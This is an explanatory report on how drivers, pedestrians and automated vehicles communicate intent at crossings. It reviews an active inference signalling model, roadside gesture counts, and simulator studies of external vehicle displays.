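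With signals, the cars no longer have to rely on chance in this way. In one run, two cars that had started level began to brake after 3.4 seconds and prompted each other, but neither fully perceived the other's prompt. The lack of a reply reduced their uncertainty only briefly, and after 4.6 seconds car B was unsure enough to prompt again. Car A noticed this time and judged that it was slightly behind. At 5.2 seconds it first signalled that it would yield, but it kept changing its estimate of which car was ahead, so it signalled continuously only from 6 seconds on. Car B then had no more reason to prompt, predicted that car A would stay behind, accelerated and crossed.

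#### How road rules can fail

With stop signs and the priority rule, cars got stuck for a different reason. In one run, each car judged the other to be slightly ahead by the time it finished its compulsory stop, so both gave way. The trailing car could also sometimes wrongly claim priority. If the leading car stopped early and the trailing car braked late and hard, the trailing car could finish its stop closer to the intersection. Both agents then believed they had priority, although fewer than 1% of such runs ended in a collision.

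Human drivers also disagree about who has priority. Strelau and Deml, in *Understanding and resolving deadlock situations*, studied German T-junctions where three cars arrive together and the rules require each to give way to another. They call this a deadlock even if nobody gets stuck. In an online study with 140 drivers, they showed videos of such junctions and asked one group of 33 who had priority. Most didn't realise that nobody did, and they often answered that the car from the right had it. They had probably applied one of the two relevant rules and overlooked the other.

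Strelau and Deml cite earlier observations in which this configuration occurred in 9% of vehicle interactions at one intersection over five hours. Disagreement about priority, which caused some of the simulated deadlocks, is therefore a realistic problem. But they also cite research in which drivers in this situation communicated mainly by speeding up or slowing down and seldom used gestures or the horn. The model may therefore exaggerate how often movement alone fails. It treats any advance by a stopped car as too risky, while a human driver might creep forward to see how the others respond.

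### Where the model falls short

The model's main weakness is that only a yielding signal or its absence changes the belief that the prompting rule depends on, so neither hard braking nor a clear priority rule makes an agent less inclined to ask. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge that their agents may be as likely to prompt when one car is far ahead, and there is hardly any doubt about who will go first, as when the two cars are level.

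The researchers suggest that their model explains why explicit signals are rare on real roads. They argue that movement and rules settle most encounters, so signals become necessary only when both fail. The simulations support the claim about when signals are necessary, but they are weaker evidence about how often people would use them, because the agents sometimes ask when they don't need to.

The theory would probably fit the rarity of signals much better if the agent could update its belief from the other car's movement. Suppose the agent starts at p = 0.5, and each moment of firm braking is four times as likely from a driver who means to yield as from one who doesn't. After one such moment, Bayes' rule raises p to 0.80, and asking still has a net value of about 0.38. After two, p is 0.94 and the net value is 0.10. After three, p is 0.98 and asking is no longer worth the effort. Such an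 agent would ask mainly when the other car's movement was ambiguous.

Schumann and colleagues recommend a change of this kind but warn that it could create a feedback loop. An agent that is confident the other car will yield also predicts that the car will move like a yielding car. If the agent then treats its own predictions as evidence, it becomes increasingly confident without having seen anything new.

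The model also assumes that agents can see each other's signals equally well at any distance. In the rescue described above, the cars first prompted each other after 3.4 seconds. By then each was about 31 metres from the intersection, so they were roughly 45 metres apart. At that distance a driver would have trouble seeing a hand or a face behind a windscreen. The model also leaves out misunderstandings. For both reasons, the perfect record of the cars with signals is probably a best case.

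Nobody has compared the signalling part of the model with human behaviour, but the driving part has better support. In their study of collision avoidance, Schumann and colleagues adjusted the model by hand to fit human responses to a braking car ahead and to an oncoming car that swerved into the driver's lane. They then tested it with the same settings on a new situation, where a car failed to give way at an intersection. The model reproduced many features of human behaviour, including when drivers reacted and which manoeuvres they chose.

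However, those tests provide little evidence about the value of asking. The researchers expected pragmatic value to drive most of the behaviour, because a driver about to crash can do little to reduce uncertainty and the other vehicle was programmed to ignore him. The best evidence for the epistemic side is that the glances simulated by Engström and colleagues follow the same general pattern as human glances. But a model that correctly predicts when people look at the road may still be wrong about when they wave at each other.

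### What changes when one of them is on foot?

A pedestrian can stop within a step, while a car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 3 metres per second squared needs about 17 metres and more than three seconds. She can safely wait at the kerb while she finds out what the driver intends, but the driver has to decide earlier. He also has more difficulty predicting what she will do from how she is moving, because someone walking towards the road may be standing still a moment later.

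This causes a problem because the agents predict that others will roughly keep their present speed. A simulated driver would therefore expect a pedestrian standing at the kerb to stay there, so it would see no risk of a collision and have no reason to slow down.

Prompting the driver might not help the pedestrian either. Under the model's rules, an agent answers a prompt only if it already plans to go second. Without a priority rule, it decides who goes first by comparing arrival times, calculated as each party's distance divided by their speed. If the pedestrian is standing still, she would never arrive by this calculation, so the driver would plan to go first and not answer. On a real road, a pedestrian who raises her hand is often asking the driver to let her cross as well as asking what he plans to do, and he may change his mind when he sees it. A model of pedestrians would have to allow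 a prompt to change the other party's plan as well as reveal it.

The pedestrian also bears nearly all of the physical harm in a collision. *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human-AI coordination* (2026) models pedestrians and vehicles, with a heavier collision penalty for pedestrians. In the model, the vehicle is more likely to pass first when neither party has an advantage in position or speed. If the same holds on real roads, a pedestrian and a driver who are equally unsure of each other will often avoid the deadlock that two evenly matched cars would reach, because the pedestrian will wait and the car will go. A deadlock becomes more likely if the driver stops and the pedestrian isn't convinced that he will stay stopped.

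#### Why the size of the harm matters

The prompting rule depends only on how uncertain the agent is, which is a serious shortcoming for a pedestrian. If she is 97% sure that the car will yield (p = 0.97), asking has almost no value under the rule. But if she steps out, she takes a 3% chance that the car won't yield, which is far too high if she could be killed.

Suppose a pedestrian loses 1 unit by waiting to see what a car does and 1,000 units by being hit, and let p be the probability she gives to the car yielding. If she can't ask, she should step out only if the chance that the car won't yield is below one in 1,000, so at p = 0.99 she should wait. A reliable answer would let her cross at once in 99 cases out of 100, so asking is worth 0.99 units to her, before subtracting the effort of asking. At p = 0.5 it is worth only 0.5 units, because half the time the answer would be "no" and she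 would have to wait anyway. In this example, the value of asking rises with p until she is certain enough to cross without an answer, whereas entropy is highest at p = 0.5 and falls as she becomes more confident.

Active inference can account for the stakes. Engström and colleagues describe information as valuable partly because it makes better plans possible, and an agent that planned what to do after each possible answer would consider the harm. The difficulty comes from how Schumann and colleagues implement prompting. They acknowledge that their model does not fully integrate choosing signals with planning movement, and they call this part of the model a proof of concept.

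Schumann, Engström and colleagues (2026) dealt with a similar problem in a later paper by the same group, *Emotion in an active inference model of human driving*. They represented a driver's arousal as uncertainty about whether there would be a collision. If they had used uncertainty about another car's position and speed, arousal could have been highest for a distant car that the driver could barely make out and lower for a nearby car about to hit him.

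Doing the same for prompts would stop agents from asking about cars that could never get in their way. But it would not be enough for a pedestrian, because entropy is the same for a 1% chance of a scratched bumper and a 1% chance of death.

#### When can a pedestrian usefully ask?

Distance also limits her, because she can see a car's movement from much farther away than she can see the driver's face. A car travelling at 10 metres per second has to start braking about 17 metres away to stop for her at a normal rate. If she can't make out a nod until the car is 10 metres away, she can probably already tell from its braking whether it will stop. A prompt is therefore likely to be most useful when the car is moving very slowly or has already stopped, because she can see the driver but can no longer tell from the car's movement whether he is waiting for her.

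## What do people and driverless vehicles signal on the road today?

If a signal helps mainly when a car is crawling or has stopped, we would expect people to signal rarely on ordinary streets and more often where traffic is slow and nobody clearly has priority. In November and December 2017, researchers from the University of Leeds and partner institutions observed pedestrians and drivers in both kinds of place, including crossings on 50 km/h roads in three cities and a station car park.

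### Seven hundred encounters in three cities

*Road users rarely use explicit communication when interacting in today's traffic* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2021) covers six road sites. Three were intersections, one each in Leeds, Athens and Munich. The other three, all in Munich, were a traffic island, a zebra crossing and a stretch of road where people jaywalk. Drivers had priority everywhere except at the zebra crossing.

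Two observers watched each encounter. One picked the next pedestrian who seemed likely to meet a vehicle and watched that person, while the other watched the driver. They started when the pedestrian was two to five metres from the road, described what they saw into a voice recorder, and afterwards filled in an app together. The app listed 99 kinds of event, which the researchers later merged into 20. The researchers dropped 288 of the 989 observations because the pedestrian and driver had not interacted, which left 701.

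| Signal | Times seen | Encounters with usable data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horn | 0 | 697 | 0% |
| Headlight flash | 2 | 697 | 0.3% |
| Driver's hand gesture | 19 | 475 | 4% |
| Pedestrian's hand gesture | 38 | 700 | 5% |

Looking was far more common. In 620 of 697 encounters, the pedestrian looked towards the approaching vehicle.

These counts are low, but they leave out eye contact, which may be the most common prompt. The researchers had meant to record it but gave up after a pilot because observers at the roadside couldn't establish it with certainty. They also have no data on the driver's hands for about a third of the encounters. They grouped gestures by form, so a wave of thanks may count the same as a request. Pedestrians gestured in about 11% of encounters at the zebra crossing and the traffic island, compared with 4% at the three intersections. At the zebra crossing, pedestrians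 already had priority and most drivers slowed down for them, so some of those gestures were probably thanks.

The total also includes 263 encounters, out of 701, in which observers noted that the vehicle kept its pace. A pedestrian who sees a car drive by at constant speed has little reason to ask what the driver intends. Some of these encounters would not be interactions under Markkula and colleagues' definition, since only the pedestrian adapted. Signals may have been much more common when the driver and pedestrian were both unsure what the other would do, but the published counts don't separate those encounters from the rest.

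#### What pedestrians said they relied on

At the three intersections, a researcher asked pedestrians who had just crossed how they had known it was safe. The sample was 67 people in Leeds, 63 in Athens and only 14 in Munich. In Leeds and Athens, people chose a larger share of the cues about the vehicle, such as speed, distance and braking, than of the cues about the driver, such as a nod or a hand gesture. About half of them said they had used no information from the driver. In Munich, the difference between the two shares was too small to distinguish from chance.

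The scoring crudely divides the number of cues a person chose by the number on offer, seven for the vehicle and five for the driver. A woman who crossed only because the driver nodded, but who also noticed the car's speed and distance, would score 20% on driver cues and 29% on vehicle cues. The result is therefore good evidence that people notice more about the car than about the driver, but weaker evidence about which one determines whether they cross.

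In the answers, 27% of pedestrians said they used eye contact to show that they wanted to cross. *A qualitative focus groups study to identify how pedestrians perceive the arrival of fully autonomous vehicles* summarises earlier work at a zebra crossing, where 84% of the pedestrians questioned said they tried to make eye contact and 4% said they made a hand gesture. The hand gesture figure is close to what Lee and colleagues' observers counted, but the eye contact figures differ so much that the setting or the wording of the question must matter a great deal.

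### Slower cars and less certain priority

Uttley, Lee and colleagues (2020) used a similar method in *Road user interactions in a shared space setting*, observing the car park at the main railway station in Leeds over four days. Cars there generally stayed below 25 km/h, and pedestrians and drivers had to work out for themselves who went first. Pedestrians used a hand movement in 17% of 66 encounters between a pedestrian and a driver. Drivers did so in 12% of the encounters in which observers could see their hands. Both shares are about three times as high as on the faster roads. With so few encounters, the true figure for pedestrians could be between roughly 10% and 27%, but even the low end is above the 5% that Lee and colleagues found.

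This is the direction the theory predicts, but people may also simply gesture more when the other person is close enough to see it. The car park observations aren't enough to separate the two explanations. Most of the gestures were thanks or offers to let the other party go first, not questions. Drivers hardly used their lights or horns here either. In 124 encounters between two drivers, the observers saw three headlight flashes and heard one horn.

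The result most relevant to the theory is that drivers more often acted decisively when the pedestrian looked towards them. Of the 43 pedestrians who looked, 16 met a driver who stopped, 15 met one who kept the same speed, and 12 met one who slowed without stopping. Of the 23 who didn't look, 15 met a driver who slowed without stopping, and 8 met one who acted more decisively. Looking made no clear difference to who went first, as the pedestrian did so in 67% of the encounters with a look and 61% of those without.

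De Winter and Dodou quote Uttley and colleagues' interpretation that drivers slow down because they are hesitating, and that a pedestrian's look prompts them to decide. If so, the look reduced uncertainty without getting the pedestrian a concession from the driver, which is close to what a pure prompt should do. But the look may have informed the driver more than the pedestrian. Slowing down is a sensible precaution when a pedestrian near the car hasn't noticed it, and becomes unnecessary once the driver sees her look.

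The evidence on drivers is also inconsistent. The focus group paper describes a study in which drivers approached a crossing faster, and braked less gradually, when they had no eye contact with the pedestrian. Both findings may be right, because a marked crossing differs from a car park, where drivers expect people to wander about. But the car-park study covered only 66 encounters, so it would be worth repeating.

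### Does a raised hand ask a question or make a request?

Several researchers have tested whether pedestrians' gestures affect drivers by sending assistants to a crossing, where they either signal or don't, and counting the drivers who stop. Counting gestures alone can't show this effect, because observers can't tell what a driver would have done without the gesture.

Nicolas Guéguen and two colleagues tested whether drivers are more likely to stop for a pedestrian who stares at them. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Safe Crossings*, four students waited at four pedestrian crossings and looked either at the driver's face until the car had stopped or passed, or just above the driver's head. Of 2,560 drivers, about 55% stopped without the stare and 68% with it. (The summary gives 55% as the share who did *not* stop, but this must be an error, because its totals of 65%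 for female pedestrians and 58% for male ones are possible only if 55% stopped.) Guéguen has also studied the effect of a pedestrian's smile.

His record of retractions is a reason to put less weight on these results. Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* (2025) covers five of his papers, including one about women's eye contact and men's later interest in them, but not the stare experiment. His university cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019, according to Retraction Watch's *Bust size and hitchhiking author to earn four more expressions of concern* (2024), but at least three of his other papers had been retracted by then or were retracted soon after. An independent repeat of the stare experiment would be stronger evidence than the original.

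Crowley-Koch (2008), in *Investigating the Effectiveness of a Raised Hand and Extended Arm*, tested both gestures at ten crossings in Chicago and West Michigan that had no lights or stop signs. Each gesture led significantly more drivers to yield. Myers (2021), in *The Effects of Pedestrian Gestures on Motorist Yielding at Two-Lane Crosswalks*, repeated the test at three crossings in Oklahoma City and again found that both worked, with no visible difference between them. *Pedestrian gestures increase driver yielding at uncontrolled mid-block road crossings* (2014) reports a similar result for crossings away from intersections.

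In the largest of these experiments, Almukdad, Muley and colleagues (2023) recorded 5,419 drivers at marked crossings on right-turn lanes in Qatar (*Assessment of different pedestrian communication strategies for improving driver behavior*).

| What the pedestrian did | Drivers who yielded |
|---|---|
| No signal | 2.0% |
| Hand gesture | 12.8% |
| Attempt to cross | 19.6% |
| Attempt to cross, wearing a vest | 24.6% |

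A hand gesture made drivers about six times as likely to yield, although seven out of eight still drove on. Starting to cross worked better than gesturing. *Exploration of Pedestrian Assertiveness and Its Association with Driver Yielding Behavior* (Shaon, Schneider and colleagues, 2018) reports a similar pattern in video from two crossings in Wisconsin. Drivers yielded to 71% of highly assertive pedestrians, 30% of moderately assertive ones and 3% of the least assertive. The study was observational, so some pedestrians may have stepped out because the car was already slowing.

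In every experiment that reported rates, the signal changed what drivers did. If a pedestrian's signal were only a question about the driver's plans, drivers who meant to keep going would still do so, and she would just find out sooner. The researchers who studied the stare suggest it may have worked because drivers took it as a silent order to stop.

At the Qatar crossings, the chance that a driver will yield is only 2%, but a pedestrian can improve it greatly by raising a hand. Signalling therefore makes sense for her, even though she has almost no uncertainty to resolve and so should not signal under Schumann and colleagues' rule for when asking is worthwhile. People who signal at a crossing like this are probably asking the driver to yield rather than trying to find out whether the driver will.

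Pedestrians may still signal to find something out. The assistants in these experiments raised a hand because they were told to, so the results show how the gesture affects drivers, not why people gesture on their own. A request also gives the pedestrian information, because the driver either grants it or doesn't.

De Winter and Dodou describe a virtual reality study in which Epke and colleagues had participants gesture towards an automated vehicle that could light up the words "I SEE YOU". Participants stopped gesturing earlier when the message appeared. It meant only that the vehicle had noticed them, not that it would give way, so they seem to have been gesturing at least partly to find out whether they had been seen. Comparing different crossings would be a better test of why pedestrians gesture. If they mostly want information, they should gesture most where drivers yield about half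 the time. If they mostly want drivers to yield, they might gesture even more where few do so without being asked, provided that asking works.

### Does the rarity of signals make displays unnecessary?

Based on their counts, Lee and colleagues suggest that automated vehicles may have only a limited need for explicit signals on faster urban roads, because people already coordinate by watching each other move.

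De Winter and Dodou add arguments for this side before giving the case against it. Pedestrians often can't see the driver, or the driver's eyes, because of darkness, reflections on the windscreen or sunglasses. Moore and colleagues found that people usually crossed without noticing a car's unusual features, and hardly changed how they walked even when nobody was in the driver's seat. On this view, a display would replace driver gestures that pedestrians mostly manage without.

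*Ghost on the Windshield* (2022) argues that averages hide the cases that matter, because road users turn to nods, waves and eye contact especially where right of way is unclear and no light or marking settles it. The paper also proposes its own display, a virtual face on the windscreen, which is easier to justify if such cases are important. De Winter, Dodou and others collected more direct evidence in a parking garage, where 36 pedestrians wearing eye-trackers often glanced at drivers, but also at the wheels and backs of cars. De Winter and Dodou suggest that people use whatever helps them predict what will happen next. In an online study they also cite, a driver's eye contact made people more willing to cross while the car was slowing or waiting, but had no effect when the car was still far away.

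The two views disagree less than they seem to. Lee and colleagues limit their conclusion to faster roads and expect more explicit communication in deadlocks and at short distances. Under the active inference account, signals should also be rare. One would therefore expect a gesture rate of 4% or 5% whether signals were superfluous or people saved them for difficult cases, so counting more gestures won't show which explanation is right. Researchers would need to identify the unclear encounters and compare how they end with and without a signal, which neither of the Leeds studies was set up to do.

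Even if unclear encounters are rare, a large fleet can have many of them. Waymo gave roughly 1.5 million rides in California in September 2026. If each ride involved just one encounter with a pedestrian, and one encounter in a hundred was unclear, there would have been about 15,000 unclear encounters that month. Most would probably have caused no more than a few seconds' delay, which may be why manufacturers and researchers can disagree about whether the same rate is a problem.

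Another weakness of the argument from rarity is that human drivers may signal little because they have few good ways to do it. They can show that they are about to turn, but as de Winter and Dodou point out, they have hardly any way to show whether they intend to keep their speed or slow down. An automated vehicle has already planned its next few seconds and could display that plan. On this view, a display doesn't have to replace a wave, so the number of waves on today's roads is weak evidence about whether it would be useful. That seems right, but anyone who wants to add a new signal to traffic then has to show that pedestrians do better with it.

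### What automated vehicles show

Turquoise marker lamps show when a car's automated system is driving. In December 2023, Mercedes-Benz announced that California and Nevada had approved the lamps for cars with its Drive Pilot system, which can take over the driving in some motorway traffic. California approved them for test cars, and Nevada approved them for production cars from the 2026 model year. The lamps are in the headlights, tail lights and wing mirrors.

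This kind of lamp is useful to people other than pedestrians. De Winter and Dodou give the example of a police officer who sees someone at the wheel making a phone call, but has no reason to issue a fine if the car is driving itself. The lamp could also help other road users make sense of a car that behaves indecisively. De Winter and Dodou compare this with aviation, where investigators have traced many accidents to pilots who were mistaken about which mode the automation was in.

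Designers favour cyan and similar colours for the lamp that shows whether a vehicle is driving itself, because these colours are neutral, unlike red and green. But de Winter and Dodou cite research in which some shades of cyan risked being confused with green. A pedestrian who mistakes a turquoise lamp for a green one could take it as permission to cross.

Waymo's planned roof-dome messages show the vehicle's intent rather than that it is driving itself. This is probably the better use of the space on a taxi with an empty driver's seat, because people nearby can often see that nobody is driving.

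A signal of intent can also help a pedestrian without addressing her. In an example from ISO's 2018 report on the subject, as de Winter and Dodou describe it, a driverless vehicle approaching a crossing shows the driver behind it that people are crossing in front. That driver can't see them and might otherwise try to overtake.

A simpler signal is a brake light on the front of the vehicle. Monzel and colleagues fitted one to each of 102 vehicles at an airport for three and a half months. The 197 staff members who answered questions about it were moderately positive. On a scale from 1 (never) to 5 (very often), they rated how often they had good experiences with the light at 3.35 on average, and bad ones at 1.99. However, they met the same vehicles repeatedly, which gave them more chance to learn the signal than most pedestrians would have.

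US and European rules require electric cars, including Waymo's electric taxis, to make an artificial noise at low speeds so that people can hear them coming. Pedestrians can tell from the noise that a car is near and whether it is speeding up or slowing down, but the noise includes no separate signal about whether the car will give way.

#### What the rules leave open

The US federal standard for vehicle lighting has long allowed manufacturers to add extra lamps as long as these don't make the required ones less effective. States have rules too, and Mercedes-Benz sought permission from California and Nevada separately for its turquoise lamps. An extra lamp that looks like a brake light or a turn signal would be hard to defend under the federal standard, which is one practical reason for choosing an unfamiliar colour.

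The 2018 international guidance did little to narrow the choice of signals. De Winter and Dodou found that it recommended visual signals in one place but left the choice between light and sound open in another. It recommended signals that are noticeable but not distracting, without explaining how to achieve this, and its main advice on appearance was to match vehicles' existing lights. ISO's newer guidance is more definite about how much a vehicle should display, with a limit of three messages. But a pedestrian who has learned what one company's roof display means may still have to learn another company's.

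## Do displays on vehicles help people cross sooner?

If a display works by reducing uncertainty, it should help most when neither the vehicle's movement nor the road rules make clear who goes first, and little when either does. It should also help little when a pedestrian's decision to cross doesn't depend on what the vehicle does. For example, someone with a five-second gap in traffic can cross a narrow street whether or not the next car stops, so a display saves her little time even if she was unsure about the car.

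Researchers have mostly tested this in simulators, with vehicles that do what their displays indicate. Wrong signals raise separate problems.

### Familiar headlights and an unfamiliar light

The Leeds researchers who counted gestures at the roadside also measured how quickly people respond to a signal. In *Learning to interpret novel eHMI* (Lee, Madigan and colleagues, 2022), 40 people crossed a virtual one-way street in a walk-in simulator. Two cars approached 2 to 5 seconds apart, at 25, 30 or 35 mph, and participants could cross between them. In half of the trials, the second car began braking 38.5 metres away and came to a stop. In half of those, it also gave a signal as it began to brake. The signal was flashing headlights for 20 participants and a slowly pulsing cyan band around the windscreen for the other 20. Nobody told the participants what either signal meant.

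The headlights shortened crossing initiation time by 1.1 seconds on average, and the light band by 0.2 seconds. Averaging the published means over speeds and repetitions shows how much the benefit depended on the gap between the cars:

| Gap between the cars | Start with flashing headlights | Start with the light band |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 1.9 s sooner | 0.6 s sooner |
| 3 seconds | 1.3 s sooner | 0.2 s sooner |
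| 4 seconds | 0.6 s sooner | 0.1 s later |
| 5 seconds | 0.5 s sooner | 0.1 s sooner |

The second car was equally likely to brake at every gap, so participants always had the same reason to be uncertain. With two seconds they could cross safely only if the car was stopping, but with five they could cross either way and didn't need to know. A rule that bases the value of information on entropy alone, as the prompting rule in the active inference model does, would not predict this pattern.

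Timing probably contributed too. When a gap of four or five seconds opened, the second car was still more than 38.5 metres away, so anyone who set off at once did so before any signal appeared.

The headlights were easier to see than the band. In a separate block of trials, participants noticed them when the car was 31 metres away on average, compared with 28 metres for the band. A car at these speeds covers those 3 metres in about a quarter of a second, so visibility explains only part of the 0.9-second difference between the two signals' effects. Familiarity probably explains much of the rest. British drivers often flash their headlights to let someone go, although the Highway Code says to flash them only to let others know you are there. The light band made almost no difference in the first block of trials, but saved about a quarter of a second in each of the next two. People can therefore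 begin to learn a new signal within an hour, at least when it appears often and always means the same thing.

### When nobody clearly has priority

Madigan, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrian interactions with Automated Vehicles*, tested the role of road rules more directly. They put 38 people at a virtual crossroads, with a zebra crossing in half of the trials. A car stopped at the junction line, then either drove on or gave way by creeping towards the pedestrian for four seconds and stopping again. The cyan band came on as the car started to creep in half of the trials where it gave way. Of the three people who mentioned the creeping in interviews afterwards, two said it encouraged them to cross and one said it made them hesitate, so this was a good moment to test a display.

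Participants set off after 7.2 seconds on average with the display and 7.8 seconds without it. The display had a detectable effect only in trials without a zebra crossing. The zebra crossing made people set off 2.9 seconds sooner, nearly five times the average effect of the display.

The theory predicts this result, but timing could also explain it. At the zebra crossing, people more often set off while the car was still braking for the junction, before the display came on, so the display may have come too late to make a difference. The two explanations are related, since people presumably set off early because the crossing gave them priority. Turning the display on during the first braking would help to tell them apart.

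Colley and colleagues compared three kinds of road user, and two of their results fit the prediction well. Participants acting as drivers wanted to turn left at an unmarked intersection where three vehicles each had to give way to another, so the rules didn't determine who should go first. These drivers entered the intersection 1.3 seconds sooner when the automated vehicle had a display. Cyclists, who already had right of way over a turning vehicle, took 1.4 seconds longer with the display. In some scenes they also looked at the vehicle more when it had a display, which may explain the delay.

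The display had no significant effect on how long pedestrians waited before stepping into the road, which is harder to explain because they had no marked crossing and so should have benefited from it. The design of the experiment gave the display little chance to help. Cars in the far lane never stopped, so pedestrians still had to find a gap there. Without a cyclist in the way, they stepped out after 13 or 14 seconds on average, which suggests that many had gone before the automated vehicle stopped for them. The light also didn't blink until the vehicle had stopped completely, which some participants complained was too late. Colley and colleagues now recommend showing the signal three to five seconds before the vehicle arrives.

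### Which message makes the difference?

A light that shows only that a vehicle is driving itself doesn't show whether it will stop, so it shouldn't make people cross sooner. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center and the University of Münster tested this in *Impact of External Human–Machine Interface Communication Strategies of Automated Vehicles* (2021). In virtual reality, 62 people met an ordinary car, an automated car with a steady cyan band, and an automated car whose band also carried a message. Depending on the group, the message was that the car was braking, that it had detected the pedestrian, or both. Participants pressed a button when they decided to cross and then started walking.

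| Vehicle that gave way | Average time of decision | Certainty about the decision (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary car | 10.89 s | 4.07 |
| Automated, status light only | 10.85 s | 4.05 |
| Automated, with a message | 10.26 s | 4.62 |

The status light had no effect, while the message made people decide about 0.6 seconds sooner. But the message came on 5.3 metres before the car began to brake, a distance a car covers in 0.64 seconds at 30 km/h, so the earlier onset could account for the whole gain. The researchers chose the distances so that people would notice the light and the braking at about the same time, though they acknowledge that the earlier onset may have led to earlier decisions.

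They had also told participants that any car that braked or showed a message would definitely stop, so once someone noticed the braking, the message added no information. It probably helped by giving the same information sooner or more visibly, which would still be useful on a road.

The researchers found no difference in timing between "I am braking" and "I have detected you". That is unsurprising when participants know that either message means the car will stop. Participants still rated the encounter as more pleasant with the braking message.

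Some evidence comes from a real-world crossing scenario in which Loew and colleagues (2022) tested light bands. *Where to Look?* (2025), a scoping review from the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society, reports that people started to cross sooner with a light band than with no display, whether the band showed that the vehicle would yield or that it had detected them. In interviews, they found the yielding message easier to understand.

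But in an earlier experiment cited by the German researchers, Clamann and colleagues found no significant difference in crossing decisions between a changing message and a static one.

### Compared with what?

These experiments measure the benefit of a display by comparing vehicles with and without it. The comparison can overstate the benefit if participants learn to expect a signal, because they may then hesitate in front of a vehicle without one.

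In the headlight experiment, the second car braked in half of all trials, and it always braked when it signalled. Each block had 36 trials without a signal, and the car braked in only 12 of them, so an unsignalled car had a one in three chance of stopping, compared with one in two across all trials. Someone who had learned this could reasonably wait longer when there was no signal, which would make the signal look more helpful than it was.

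The published means contain a hint of this. In the first block, the headlight group took 3.3 seconds on average to set off in front of cars that braked without a signal. The light-band group, who saw the same cars, took 2.6 seconds. By the third block the difference had shrunk to about 0.1 seconds. The initial 0.7-second difference may have been chance, since each group had 20 people, but it is large compared with most effects researchers attribute to displays.

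Eisele (2025), in *Effects of Novel eHMIs on Pedestrian-Vehicle Interactions*, found that exposure to displays also changed how people behaved around ordinary human-driven cars, and that the size of the change depended on how common the displays were. An experiment with one car at a time might therefore miss effects that occur in a city with a few equipped taxis among thousands of ordinary cars. For example, pedestrians might cross half a second sooner in front of a taxi but a fraction of a second later than before in front of other vehicles.

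### Sooner, safer or more trusted

Crossing sooner saves time for pedestrians and traffic, but pedestrians' safety also depends on what they do when a vehicle is not going to stop.

*Designing Safer Pedestrian Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports a virtual-reality experiment at the University of Minho in Portugal, in which 41 people judged whether to cross between an ordinary car and an automated one that did not always yield. The cars travelled at 35 to 50 km/h with gaps of 2 to 4 seconds, and each person completed 144 trials. The researchers explained beforehand that a steady light meant the automated car would yield and a flashing light meant it would not. People started crossing sooner when the car signalled that it would yield, and crossed less often when it signalled that it would not, so they were evidently responding to the meaning of the light. The strongest argument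 that such displays improve safety is that they can keep people on the kerb when a car won't stop.

Among people who crossed in front of a car that didn't stop, the display had no significant effect on collisions or on how much time they had to spare. The researchers divided collisions by crossings rather than by trials, so the collision rate leaves out anyone the display persuaded to wait. There were also too few collisions to detect anything but a large effect. Participants pressed a button instead of walking, so the researchers had to calculate collisions from assumed walking speeds of 1.4 to 1.8 metres per second, although a real pedestrian who saw the car coming could run or jump back.

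The reduction in crossings may not be robust either. In an earlier experiment by the same team, in which participants did walk, people crossed *more* often when the display signalled that the car wouldn't stop. That display used different colours, which the team has since changed to avoid confusion.

As in the headlight experiment, the effect depended on when the light came on. With a three-second gap, the "not yielding" signal clearly reduced crossings at 35 and 40 km/h but hardly at all at 45 and 50 km/h. The light switched on when the car was 35 metres from the pedestrian. At the two lower speeds, the car was already closer than that when the gap opened, so people could see the signal before deciding, which they could not do at the higher speeds.

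In the last trial of the German experiment, another car turned into the street from the other side as soon as the participant decided to cross in front of a yielding car with a message. Only two people looked that way while crossing, and the other 97% of trials ended in a near miss. But the researchers ran this trial only with a message on the yielding car, so the result doesn't show whether people would have looked more carefully in front of an ordinary one. In the remaining trials, people checked for traffic from the other side about equally often, regardless of the kind of vehicle they faced.

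#### Why ratings and behaviour come apart

Across the three roles in their experiment, Colley and colleagues found that the display raised perceived safety from 0.6 to 1.6 on a scale from −3 to 3, and trust from 3.0 to 3.7 out of 5. Despite these large differences, the pedestrians were no quicker. In the headlight experiment, people set off more than a second sooner when the headlights flashed, but felt almost equally safe, rating their safety 3.38 out of 4 with the signal and 3.36 without.

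The second result makes sense if people wait until they feel safe. They will then report feeling safe whether or not they saw a signal, and any benefit from the signal will be a shorter wait.

Expectations may have inflated the ratings that Colley and colleagues collected. They write that they didn't explain the display, because they wanted to see whether people understood it intuitively. But before each scene with a display, participants read that the strip would blink as soon as the vehicle intended to let them cross. Before the other scenes, they read that the vehicles would not communicate through a display. Someone who has just learned that a helpful feature is missing may well rate the vehicle lower.

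Studies also disagree about mental effort. Participants in that experiment found the task less demanding with the display, rating it 7.8 on a 20-point scale, compared with 10.2 without it. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Are eHMIs always helpful?* that displays distracted pedestrians and increased their mental load on a virtual four-lane street where several vehicles had displays. Messages about the vehicle, such as "Braking", were more demanding than instructions such as "Walk". Perhaps one display reduces mental effort but several competing displays increase it. However, 35 of the 45 participants worked in or researched transport, so they were hardly typical pedestrians.

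### What the reviews add

*Where to Look?* covers 27 articles published between 2019 and 2024, all using virtual reality, walk-in simulators or field tests. It concludes that almost any display leads to quicker decisions than none. Some of the articles, though, found that adding a display or changing a detail of its design made no difference. Joisten and colleagues found that an icon did not make people feel safer, and Zheng and colleagues found no difference in decision time between displays on the grille, the windscreen and the roof.

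The review groups findings by theme rather than pooling them into an average effect, so it can't show how large the typical benefit is or how much smaller it would be if any unpublished disappointing results were included. Selective publication is a concern because individual experiments have about 40 to 60 participants and measure gains of half a second.

Some of the review's summaries also need checking against the original papers. Madigan and colleagues found that a display made a difference only where there was no zebra crossing, but according to the review, they found that a zebra crossing further increased people's intention to cross when there was a display. The review also recommends both slowly pulsing light bands and flashing headlights for quick reactions, although Lee and colleagues found the pulsing band a much weaker signal than the headlights. Its case for flashing light bars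 is better, because Faas and Baumann, using a car with a hidden driver, found that people started crossing sooner with a flashing bar than with a steady or sweeping one.

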